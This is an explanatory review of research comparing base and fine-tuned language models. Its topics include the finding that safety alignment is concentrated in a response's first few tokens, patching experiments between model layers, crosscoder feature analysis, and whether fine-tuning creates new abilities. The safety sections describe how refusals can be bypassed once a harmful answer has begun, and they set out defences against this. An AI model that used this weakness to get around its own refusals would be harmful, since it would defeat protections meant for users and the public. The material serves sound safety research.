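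By contrast, Shen and colleagues report that choosing positions by the base model's entropy alone still recovered most of the improvement at small replacement rates, with the larger reasoning model supplying the tokens. The base model's entropy can thus replace the tuned model for choosing positions, but nothing the researchers tried with the base model alone could replace the tuned model's tokens.

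## Why is the change behind refusals concentrated in the first words?

Training can make a chat model refuse harmful requests by changing little more than the first few words of its responses. Once a response begins with "I cannot", even the base model usually continues it as a refusal, so the later words need little training. Chat models also diverge most from their base models at the start of ordinary responses, but when a request is harmful, the opening largely determines whether the response is safe.

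### Divergence on harmful answers

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues paired each of 330 harmful requests from a safety benchmark with a harmful answer written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safety training. They then computed KL(tuned‖base) at every token of these answers, using the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and the two corresponding versions of Gemma 7B. In both families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

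None of the four models wrote the text they scored, which affects what the low divergence means. In a chat model's own refusal, low divergence at later tokens is harmless, because both models are predicting more of the refusal. In a harmful answer, it means the chat model predicts the rest of the answer much as the base model does. Protection that depends on the first few words is therefore fragile, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports the same weakness in more recent open models.

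### Refusal openings

Refusals begin in very few ways. On the same 330 requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a tuned version of Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Qi and colleagues then made the base models start with phrases of this kind and write the rest themselves. GPT-4 judged whether each response was harmful. The table gives the share of harmful responses for three of the five phrases:

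| Opening | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Across the five forced openings, the base Llama model's rate of harmful responses ranged from 2.1% to 16.4%. Without a forced opening, the rate was 0% for the chat version of Llama and 2.1% for the chat version of Gemma. A few words therefore close most of the gap between the base and chat models. "I apologize" alone works less well, probably because an apology can lead into many things besides a refusal.

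The base models may not have written good refusals, though. The test counts only harmful responses, so rambling or irrelevant text would also pass.

### Why training can stop at the opening

The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

p(answer) = p(first token) × p(rest, given the first token)

If training lowers the probability of an answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0005, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if the probability of the rest given that token stays the same. DPO's loss depends only on the total log-probability of each response, so lowering the first token's log-probability by 6.9 has the same effect on the loss as lowering the log-probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.069.

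Training rarely requires the model to change more than its first words. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses for SFT have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the reward cannot penalise the text that would follow one. Preference data may add to the effect, since *Shallow Preference Signals* found that early tokens often distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones.

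Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves that the training signal vanishes after the point where a response's harmfulness is settled. The reason is easiest to see for a single token. Suppose that the first 20 tokens already determine the harmfulness score, A, of the complete response. Every possible 21st token v then leads to the same score, and the average update at that position is

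A Σ p(v) ∇log p(v) = A ∇Σ p(v) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Reinforcement learning would have no reason to change the 21st token, even if the model did produce the harmful beginning.

### The argument from autoregressive consistency

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, make a different argument, which covers SFT and DPO. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun. They assume that it holds for all the safety training data, both refusals and harmful answers. This means that for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

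Their first proposition is that, at every position after t_c,

‖∇p‖ < C√(2ε)

The left side is the size of the gradient of the next-token distribution with respect to the weights, and C is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights. The proof relies on the softmax property described earlier, that a confident prediction hardly moves when its scores change. The early tokens therefore contribute most of the gradient of the SFT and DPO losses, according to a second proposition. A theorem extends this result to a fixed number of training steps. If the steps are small enough, the later predictions stay close to the base model's throughout.

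The researchers checked how realistic the assumption is on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. The paper describes this as support for only a "soft" version of the assumption.

This difference changes the proposition's limit, which is 0.14C when ε is 0.01 and C when ε is 0.5. Every softmax prediction satisfies a limit of C, however uncertain it is. An average of 0.5 could still include many nearly certain tokens, whose gradients would be small. The argument therefore makes a weaker signal at later tokens plausible, but it doesn't establish that the signal nearly disappears. It would also apply equally to any response that becomes predictable after its opening, because it doesn't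 depend on the training text being a refusal.

### The same pattern without training

Divergence can peak early even between two models with the same weights. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that had received an extra safety instruction. Both were given the same responses to 500 harmful prompts, and the model had written those responses without the instruction. A symmetric form of KL divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after about the 30th. It was especially high at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting such as the asterisks for bold type.

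The instruction changed the model's predictions mainly at the opening, just as safety training does. Once an answer is under way, it probably outweighs the instruction, so both copies of the model predict more of the same answer. Weak gradients at later tokens can't explain this result, because it involved no gradients, but they may still contribute to the pattern in trained models.

Models can still refuse later in a response, however. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes a defence that inserts, partway through a harmful answer, the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then often starts refusing. So its predictions at later tokens depend partly on whether the text looks like a place where a refusal could begin.

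### Training a model to recover mid-answer

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the change past the first words by adding the missing kind of example, in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately. Otherwise, the text began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to break off and refuse. They also included harmless instructions with the chat model's original responses, to preserve its normal behaviour.

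After retraining, the model diverged much more from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers. In the paper's robustness tests, the rate of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 4.5% in one case and from 36.5% to 18.4% in another. In a test of general helpfulness, the retrained model's responses beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to assess a request's safety before answering. A grading model scores whether the reasoning identifies harmful intent, whether the reasoning and answer are consistent and free of harmful content, and whether the answer offers useful alternatives. Divergence from the starting model was high throughout responses on safety data and low on general data. The starting model was already a reasoning model, so the divergence reflects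 only the added safety training.

Low divergence on general data did not rule out side effects. Even after training designed to prevent unnecessary refusals, the model refused 22.3% of the harmless requests, many of which resembled harmful ones, across three tests. The starting model refused 4.7%.

Fu and colleagues instead let the change concentrate in the opening. The model writes its own responses, and training moves its predictions towards those of a copy of itself that has been given a safety instruction. Where the two already agree, mostly later in the response, training changes little. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average rate of harmful responses over three tests fell from 65.9% to 15.4%, compared with 19.0% after SFT on safe responses that the model had written itself. The new method also preserved more reasoning ability, with an average score of 48.0, compared with 44.3 after SFT and 51.7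 before any safety training. A model can therefore become much safer without large changes throughout its responses.

### Does high divergence later on mean safety?

High divergence at later tokens does not show that the model has become safer, because KL divergence measures only the size of a difference. A model that continued a harmful answer in French, or as a bulleted list, could diverge from its base model as much as one that stopped to refuse.

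Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, deliberately increased the divergence between a chat model and its base model. At each step, their program finds the tokens that the base model rates as more probable than the chat model does, and lowers each one's score by a multiple of the difference between the two models' scores. On harmful requests, this raised the KL divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B from about 1.8 to 10 at early positions and from about 0.5 to 6 at later ones. Harmful responses in a robustness test fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most scores on general tests changed by no more than one or two points.

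The method clearly made the model safer in that test. But the rise in divergence isn't independent evidence of this, because the program is designed to push the model away from its base. The tokens it penalised most often were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. Bach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that safety training also changes general language habits. Alternatively, the program may strengthen everything that distinguishes the chat model from its base, including its formatting and its refusals.

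*ShallowDefend* (2026) separates these effects better by comparing three models: a base model, a safety-trained version and an unaligned version. The safety-trained and unaligned versions both stay far from the base model throughout the response. But the divergence due to safety training peaks near where the model states its decision about the request, then vanishes. If the researchers had compared only the safety-trained version with the base model, they could have mistaken a lasting change in format for deep safety training. The same problem could affect the results for *SAVeR²*, whose training also teaches a set structure for the reasoning.

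A signed measure is more informative. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the log-probability difference between an unaligned model and the aligned one, which is positive where safety training has made a token of an unsafe response less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, the difference averaged 3.3 after the baseline training (a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely) and 9.0 after the paper's staged method (about 8,100 times less likely). This shows that the model avoids the given wording, but it could still express the same meaning in other words. To find out whether it does, researchers would also need to let the model continue from each position and judge what it writes.

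Conversely, protecting a model doesn't require it to diverge much from the original. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) trains a model to insert a special warning token when its text becomes harmful. A KL penalty keeps its predictions after that token close to the original model's. The rest of the text barely changes, but a program can detect the harm by looking for the token.

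*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) restricted the training signal to 50 vocabulary tokens associated with refusing. The average rate of harmful responses over seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no loss of general ability, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These were small further improvements, since both models had already had safety training.

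### Newer models

Bach and colleagues found the early peak in Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, so it is not limited to models from 2023. Refusals have also remained uniform in at least one newer model. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to 22 tokens found in refusals. For Qwen3-8B, the same token was the most probable of the 22 on 98.6% of harmful requests, compared with 61.3% for the older Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

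Other evidence suggests that safety training now affects more than the first words of a response. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), fully aligned versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo gave far fewer harmful responses even when they did not explicitly refuse. Mistral-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, either gave harmful responses or lost much of its general ability under the same conditions. These models differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison is only suggestive.

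None of these studies reports divergence by position for a base model and chat model released in 2026. Reasoning models also complicate the measurement because they may assess a request at length before they begin their answer, so the words that determine whether they refuse could come hundreds of tokens into the response.

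## What happens inside the network at a token where the models diverge?

At the first token where a chat model and its base model disagree, the chat model's later layers strongly favour its choice of token when they follow its own earlier layers, but much less when they follow the base model's. A model trained on mathematics is a clear exception. Studies that break the internal difference between the models into smaller parts suggest that fine-tuning often makes existing features respond in new situations, though their methods can't rule out that it also creates new features.

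### Layers, residual states and patching

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). At each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual state. Each layer computes an adjustment from the states at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the state at that position. After the last layer, the output head turns the state at the final position into the token scores.

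Patching means copying internal states from one run of a network into another. In ordinary activation patching, as *Weight Patching* (2026) explains, researchers run one model on two inputs, such as a clean prompt and a corrupted one, whereas in cross-model patching they run two models on the same input. They can copy states between a base model and its tuned version because tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the numbers in the two models' states largely keep the same meaning.

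### The four-cell test

Zhou used cross-model patching to find out whether the changes in a tuned model's later layers work by themselves. Both models decode greedily from the same plain prompt until their top tokens differ. Call the tuned model's choice t⁺ and the base model's choice t⁻. Let U be the residual states from the earlier layers and L the later layers, with B for base and T for tuned. The margin is

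Y(U, L) = score(t⁺) − score(t⁻)

Zhou calculated it for all four combinations of earlier states and later layers. The effect of switching to the tuned model's later layers is

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_T) − Y(U_B, L_B)

after the base model's state, and

Δ_T = Y(U_T, L_T) − Y(U_T, L_B)

after the tuned model's state. The difference between them is the interaction:

C = Δ_T − Δ_B

If C is near zero, the later layers have the same effect whichever model did the earlier processing. If C is positive, part of their effect depends on the tuned model's earlier layers.

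Zhou tested five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting and safety, switching models about 60% of the way up the stack. On average, the tuned model's later layers added 0.76 to the margin when starting from the base model's state and 2.44 when starting from the tuned model's. These increases multiply the probability of t⁺ relative to t⁻ by about 2 and 11, respectively. The difference between them, the interaction, averaged 1.68 and was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 for Mistral 7B.

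Switching the later layers changed the top token about half the time after either the base or the tuned state. But it made t⁺, the tuned model's choice, the top token in only 22% of cases after the base state, compared with 51% after the tuned state. So on base states, the new later layers often change the prediction to something other than t⁺.

Zhou tested whether the interaction arises because training rotated the models' internal coordinates, which could make the later layers process the other model's state incorrectly. A rotation fitted to align the two models on half the prompts barely changed the interaction on the other half, where it was 1.62 with the rotation and 1.61 without it. The interaction was positive at every switching point tested, though it shrank to 0.34 when only the final layer changed. At randomly chosen later disagreements it was 56% as large as at the first one, so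 the main figures probably overstate the effect at a typical disagreement.

### Models that differ in their dependence

A large change in the later layers does not always depend on the earlier ones. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, the later layers added 3.43 to the margin on mathematics prompts when they received the base model's intermediate state, and 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own. The interaction, −0.15, was indistinguishable from zero.

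Zhou also compared seven tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a broader set of 1,400 prompts:

| Tuned model | Interaction C |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tülu 3, final version | 2.20 |

The first disagreement with the base model can fall at a different token after each stage of Tülu 3's training, so the increases don't measure what each stage contributed. Zhou trained two further versions to predict code and biomedical text, and their interactions were close to zero on these prompts. So further training doesn't automatically create the dependence, but released models differ in too many ways for us to identify what does.

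### Familiar instructions and invented codes

To isolate one cause, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical responses to the same problems. The responses came in four forms: plain, JSON, XML, or spelled backwards. One version of the training data used an ordinary instruction to request the form, and the other used an invented code such as "::DAX::". Both versions had 1,928 examples, and the training settings were the same.

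The test measured the margin at the first token of the response, comparing the required token with the base model's favourite alternative. The table gives the interaction for three training runs on each base model:

| Base model | Familiar instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
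| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The code increased the interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Nearly all responses had the requested form, so the difference isn't due to one group failing to learn the task. Zhou suggests that the base model's earlier layers already represent what "answer in JSON" means, whereas the tuned model's earlier layers have to learn what the code means before its later layers can act on it.

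The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The results vary widely between runs, and two of the three Llama models trained on codes still had negative interactions. Zhou also changed the alternative token after the first analysis, because the original rule gave different alternatives for the two kinds of prompt in nearly every case. Using only the required token's score, the average difference was still positive for both models, but it fell to 2.15 for Qwen.

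### Changes made before the response begins

Some of the difference at a divergent token comes from how the tuned model processed the prompt. A model stores two vectors for each token it reads, a key and a value, which its attention mechanism uses to predict later tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had one model write a response using the keys and values that another had stored. They compared three instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters with versions fine-tuned on 12 narrow tasks.

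Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the original model when it was given the fine-tuned models' stored prompt. Broader tendencies, such as giving harmful advice after training on bad medical advice, often transferred too. Skills such as converting Georgian spelling into pronunciation mostly didn't, and needed the fine-tuned weights as the model wrote its response. Giving the fine-tuned models the original model's stored prompt removed most of the habits but left most of the skills.

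This resembles the contrast between chat models and OpenMath2, although Zhou divided the computation by layer, and Loos and Eberle by token. The transfer was concentrated at a few positions, especially the chat template's markers and the last token of the prompt. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may be why training stored so much of the change there. The pattern also depends on the training method. Loos and Eberle's main experiments trained small added matrices, and models relied less on the stored prompt when the learning rate was higher or all the weights were trained.

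In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a similar concentration when models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI. On textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B had a sensitivity of 0.43 and the version after SFT had −0.04, where zero means guessing and a negative score means the model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. Copying the base model's states into the SFT model halfway through its layers restored sensitivity to 0.41 when the copied states came from the question after the text. Copying the states of the text made no clear difference. In lower layers, the text's states accounted for part of the change in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

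### Hybrids can behave unlike either model

A patched network is a combination that training never produced, so its behaviour may not lie between that of the two originals. When Laubrock combined the first eight layers of the SFT version of Apertus with the base model's remaining layers, the hybrid scored −0.50, well below either original. A hybrid with only the first layer from the SFT version scored 0.73, above both. Of 18 such hybrids, six scored reliably outside the range of the originals.

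On a different task, judging whether factual statements were true, none of 14 Apertus hybrids did. But both original models were good at that task and close to guessing on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can more easily reorder the answers. Laubrock concludes that combining layers shows which weights are enough to transfer a difference to another network, but not where the original network computes it.

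In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) gradually replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with those of the chat model and asked each hybrid who had trained it. In their free-text answers, the early hybrids named ChatGPT and OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma and Google only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. The researchers guess that the chat layers represented being a chatbot and the base layers turned that into the chatbot most common in their training data.

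The four-cell test measures only how well two parts of a network work together at one token. Zhou also found a positive interaction when scoring fixed eight-token continuations, but the hybrids didn't write them. The forced-token test on school mathematics doesn't show how the hybrids would continue a text either, because the ordinary tuned model wrote everything after the forced token.

### Splitting the difference into features

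Patching shows which layers or positions matter but not what their states represent. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by approximating each state h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ f_j d_j

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, f_j is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

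*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version of the crosscoder for comparing models. It learns one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has a single activation f_j but two directions, one per model. If the base model's direction shrinks to zero while the chat model's doesn't, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

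Many of these "chat-only" features turned out to be artefacts. The original training method keeps activations sparse with the penalty

Σ f_j ( ‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖ )

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two problems with it. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero even though the concept is present. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept in two at no cost. Suppose that a concept has an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared feature incurs a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, and a base-only feature plus a chat-only feature incur 3 + 3 = 6.

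Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The original method produced 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but most also helped to explain the base model's states. They then replaced the sparsity penalty with a limit of 100 active features per token on average, which largely eliminated these false chat-only features. The remaining chat-only features were easier to interpret. Several responded to different grounds for refusal, and others to personal questions about the model or to false statements by the user. One activated strongly on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the claim that it is in Paris.

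To test whether the features affect predictions, the researchers added them to the base model's states and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Using the whole dictionary reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine early tokens. Both reductions are relative to running the base states through the chat layers without the added features, so they aren't shares of the full difference between the two models.

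Template markers mattered here too. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these markers. Using the chat model's states at the markers and the base model's states everywhere else reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features.

### From a high-KL token to a feature

Crosscoders are also biased towards shared features, because one shared feature improves the approximation of both models. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) counters the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model.

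A simpler option is to train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' states, h_chat − h_base. Subtracting cancels out whatever the models share. In Dumas and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, this difference autoencoder recovered 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. With a dictionary of only 2,304 features, it still recovered 82%.

Difference autoencoders can also connect a divergent token to particular features. Dumas and colleagues describe a procedure from concurrent work that starts at a token where the KL divergence between base and chat predictions is high. It then estimates how much each feature would reduce the divergence if added to the base model's state. The estimate, or attribution, for feature j is the slope

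a_j = ∂/∂λ KL( base with λd_j added ‖ chat ), at λ = 0

where λ is the amount added. The feature with the most negative slope is the best candidate for explaining the disagreement.

Softmax shrinks the effect of score changes wherever the base model is confident, so slopes there are small and hard to compare with slopes at other positions. A slope also describes only the effect of adding a very small amount of a feature, so researchers have to add a realistic amount and run the model again to confirm that the feature matters.

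### Old features in new situations

A feature that looks specific to the chat model may be an old feature that training has made active in different situations. A crosscoder uses the same activation for both models, so it can't represent that change within one feature and may label the old feature as chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish such a feature from a new one.

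*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) argues that features already in the base model explain much of the change. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. The autoencoders' approximation of the activations became only 7–9% worse, and most of that increase in error came from switching from web text to conversations rather than from changing models.

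The researchers then gave both models the same web text and selected the tokens where the models' states differed most in direction, about 13–17% of the total. At these tokens, the base dictionary's approximation of the chat model's state was still closer to that state than the base model's state was. But the models shared only about 18 to 67 of the 100 features active in each model, an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.1 to 0.5. The researchers call this change in active features "feature drift".

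The evidence that the features keep their meaning is weaker. A dictionary of 65,536 directions can approximate many states, including some that the base model never produces. Any two states that differ this much would also lose some overlap, and the study doesn't compare the chat model's change with an arbitrary change of the same size.

Its refusal case gives more direct evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers took the average state just before the response begins on harmful requests and subtracted the average at the same point on harmless ones. Earlier work had found that this difference, the "refusal direction", controls whether a chat model refuses. They tried to rebuild it from the 64 base-dictionary features that harmful requests activated most in the chat model, and again from the 64 that those requests activated most in the base model. Only five features were in both sets.

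| Result | Chat model's features | Base model's features |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the refusal direction (1 = identical) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | below 5% |

Directions from the base model's dictionary can therefore control refusal in the chat model, which supports the idea that training reuses them. But a similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, and that part could include something new. The two models also received the requests in different formats, which may account for some of the difference between their features.

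## Does fine-tuning add abilities or select among existing ones?

At single tokens, fine-tuning mostly selects among existing options. The tokens that reinforcement learning promotes usually already had a fair probability under the base model. But a long series of such choices can produce a response that the base model would almost never write, so the answer depends on what counts as new. A token is new if the base model gave it almost no probability at that point, and a whole response is new if the base model would practically never write it or anything equivalent. A skill is new if the tuned model can solve a kind of problem that the base model can't.

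### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) is the best-known statement of the view that chat training mainly selects among existing abilities. According to its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. Alignment, here meaning training to be a good assistant, then "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

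To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and responses, about 750,000 tokens, without any reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared its responses to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The model could also hold a conversation over several turns, although none of the 1,000 examples was a conversation. Adding 30 example conversations made it much better at this.

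The model can hardly have learned its facts or its command of language from so few examples. But the raters judged which response they preferred, and those preferences are weak evidence of how well the model handles harder tasks in mathematics or programming.

### Three examples in the prompt

Lin and colleagues used no fine-tuning. They put a 1,011-token prompt before each question, consisting of a general instruction and three sample exchanges, and let the base model continue. The sample answers imitated the style of chat models, with an engaging opening, a detailed list and a friendly summary. In one exchange, the user asked for ways to torture a friend, and the reply gave constructive suggestions instead.

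The test used the same 1,000 instructions as their token-level comparison. GPT-4 rated responses to the ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to the harmful ones. The table gives the average over these six qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Base model | Plain template | Three styled examples | Official tuned version |
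|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, the prompt worked better than the official tuning. A prompt of 1,011 tokens can't contain the knowledge needed to answer 1,000 varied questions, so the base models must already have had most of it.

The style of the examples mattered. With ordinary sample answers in the prompt, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. Even its factuality score was lower, at 3.56 versus 4.16 with the styled examples. The longer, more detailed answers produced with the styled examples may have been more accurate, or their style may have raised the judge's scores.

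The test also distinguishes poorly between models of different ability. The prompted Llama 2 70B scored within 0.06 points of GPT-4, although Lin and colleagues found the open models weaker at programming and mathematics. They accept that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for interactive agents.

### How much information does a task need?

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples, which cover many subjects, with training on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. Training on the task itself led to far better results on it, so fine-tuning can improve more than conversational style. This doesn't show that fine-tuning created the ability, because 1,000 solutions are probably too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch.

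Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the hypothesis a definition that researchers can measure. For a task T, a required score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so all three ways of adapting a model can be measured on the same scale. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

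Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs that work. They used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Reaching the best performance typically took megabytes or gigabytes with a base model, while a tuned model needed a program several orders of magnitude shorter to reach the same level.

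The new definition helps answer an objection that the paper attributes to Lambert, among others. The objection is that if the ability were already present, a little training should bring it out fully, yet scores on many tasks keep rising as training continues. Under the new definition, the ability can already be present while scores keep rising, because the base model makes high performance possible and further training makes it much easier to reach.

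However, the measure counts only the finished program, not the work of finding it. There are 2^1,200,000 possible programs of 151 kilobytes, so a short one can still be very hard to find. Reinforcement learning may contribute mainly by doing this search.

### Are the promoted tokens new?

*Sparse but Critical* provides the most direct evidence that RLVR selects existing tokens. At positions where the JS divergence was above 0.1, the tuned and base models still had the same top token about 30% of the time, so training had changed only how much probability that token received. The base model's top three tokens included the DAPO model's top token over 80% of the time and the SimpleRL model's over 90% of the time. So when the top token did change, the new one had ranked second or third in the base model more than 70% of the time for DAPO and about 85% for SimpleRL.

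Tokens with a base probability below 0.01 were almost absent for SimpleRL, and their share for DAPO was only about 5%. But in the DAPO replacement experiment described earlier, the JS divergence was above 0.08 at about 410 positions per response. If the share were similar at those positions, each response would contain around 20 tokens that the base model samples less than once in 100 attempts. *Sparse but Critical* cautions that promoting such unlikely tokens, though rare, may be important, since the stronger model does it more often.

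Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found even greater overlap in four pairs of Qwen models. They had each base model solve the MATH-500 problems by greedy decoding and recorded the tuned model's top token at every position. It differed from the base model's at 1.0–4.1% of positions, where its average rank in the base model was 2.1 to 2.4, so it was usually the base model's second choice. The paper states that the tuned model's top token was always among the base model's top five, but its table shows exceptions at 0.01–0.12% of all positions, or about 1–3% of the positions where the top tokens differed.

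The same paper reports that supplying the tuned model's token at every disagreement reproduces the tuned model's accuracy exactly. This had to happen because, with greedy decoding, such a mixture writes the same response as the tuned model. The replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more informative because the base model samples wherever the two models' top tokens agree.

### Can familiar tokens form a new response?

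Suppose that a response contains 40 uncertain choices, and that the base model gives the required token a probability of 0.25 each time. The probability of making all 40 choices is

0.25⁴⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²⁵

or about 10⁻²⁴. Each token could easily be the base model's second choice, yet the model would need about 10²⁴ attempts, on average, to write this response. A token-level comparison would classify every choice as selection.

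Taken alone, this number exaggerates how new the response is, because any particular long text is improbable, including the base model's own responses. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all responses that solve the problem. If tokens with a combined probability of 0.75 would work equally well at each of the 40 positions, the base model succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. If only five of the choices matter and each requires one particular token, it succeeds about once in 1,000.

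Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how predictable a tuned model's solutions are to its base model. They used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log p over the tokens of a response, where p is the probability the base model assigns to each token. On two AIME problems, with 16 responses to each, the tuned model's solutions had perplexities at the lower end of the range for the base model's own responses. The solutions were therefore at least as predictable to the base model, token by token, as its own typical responses.

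But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even for a very improbable response. If the 40 choices above occurred in a 1,000-token response and the base model assigned probability 1 to all the remaining tokens, the perplexity would be only 1.06. Perplexity also doesn't show how often the base model would produce a correct solution. Measuring that requires sampling many responses.

### What many attempts reveal

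If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, while a large k also reflects correct solutions that the model finds only rarely.

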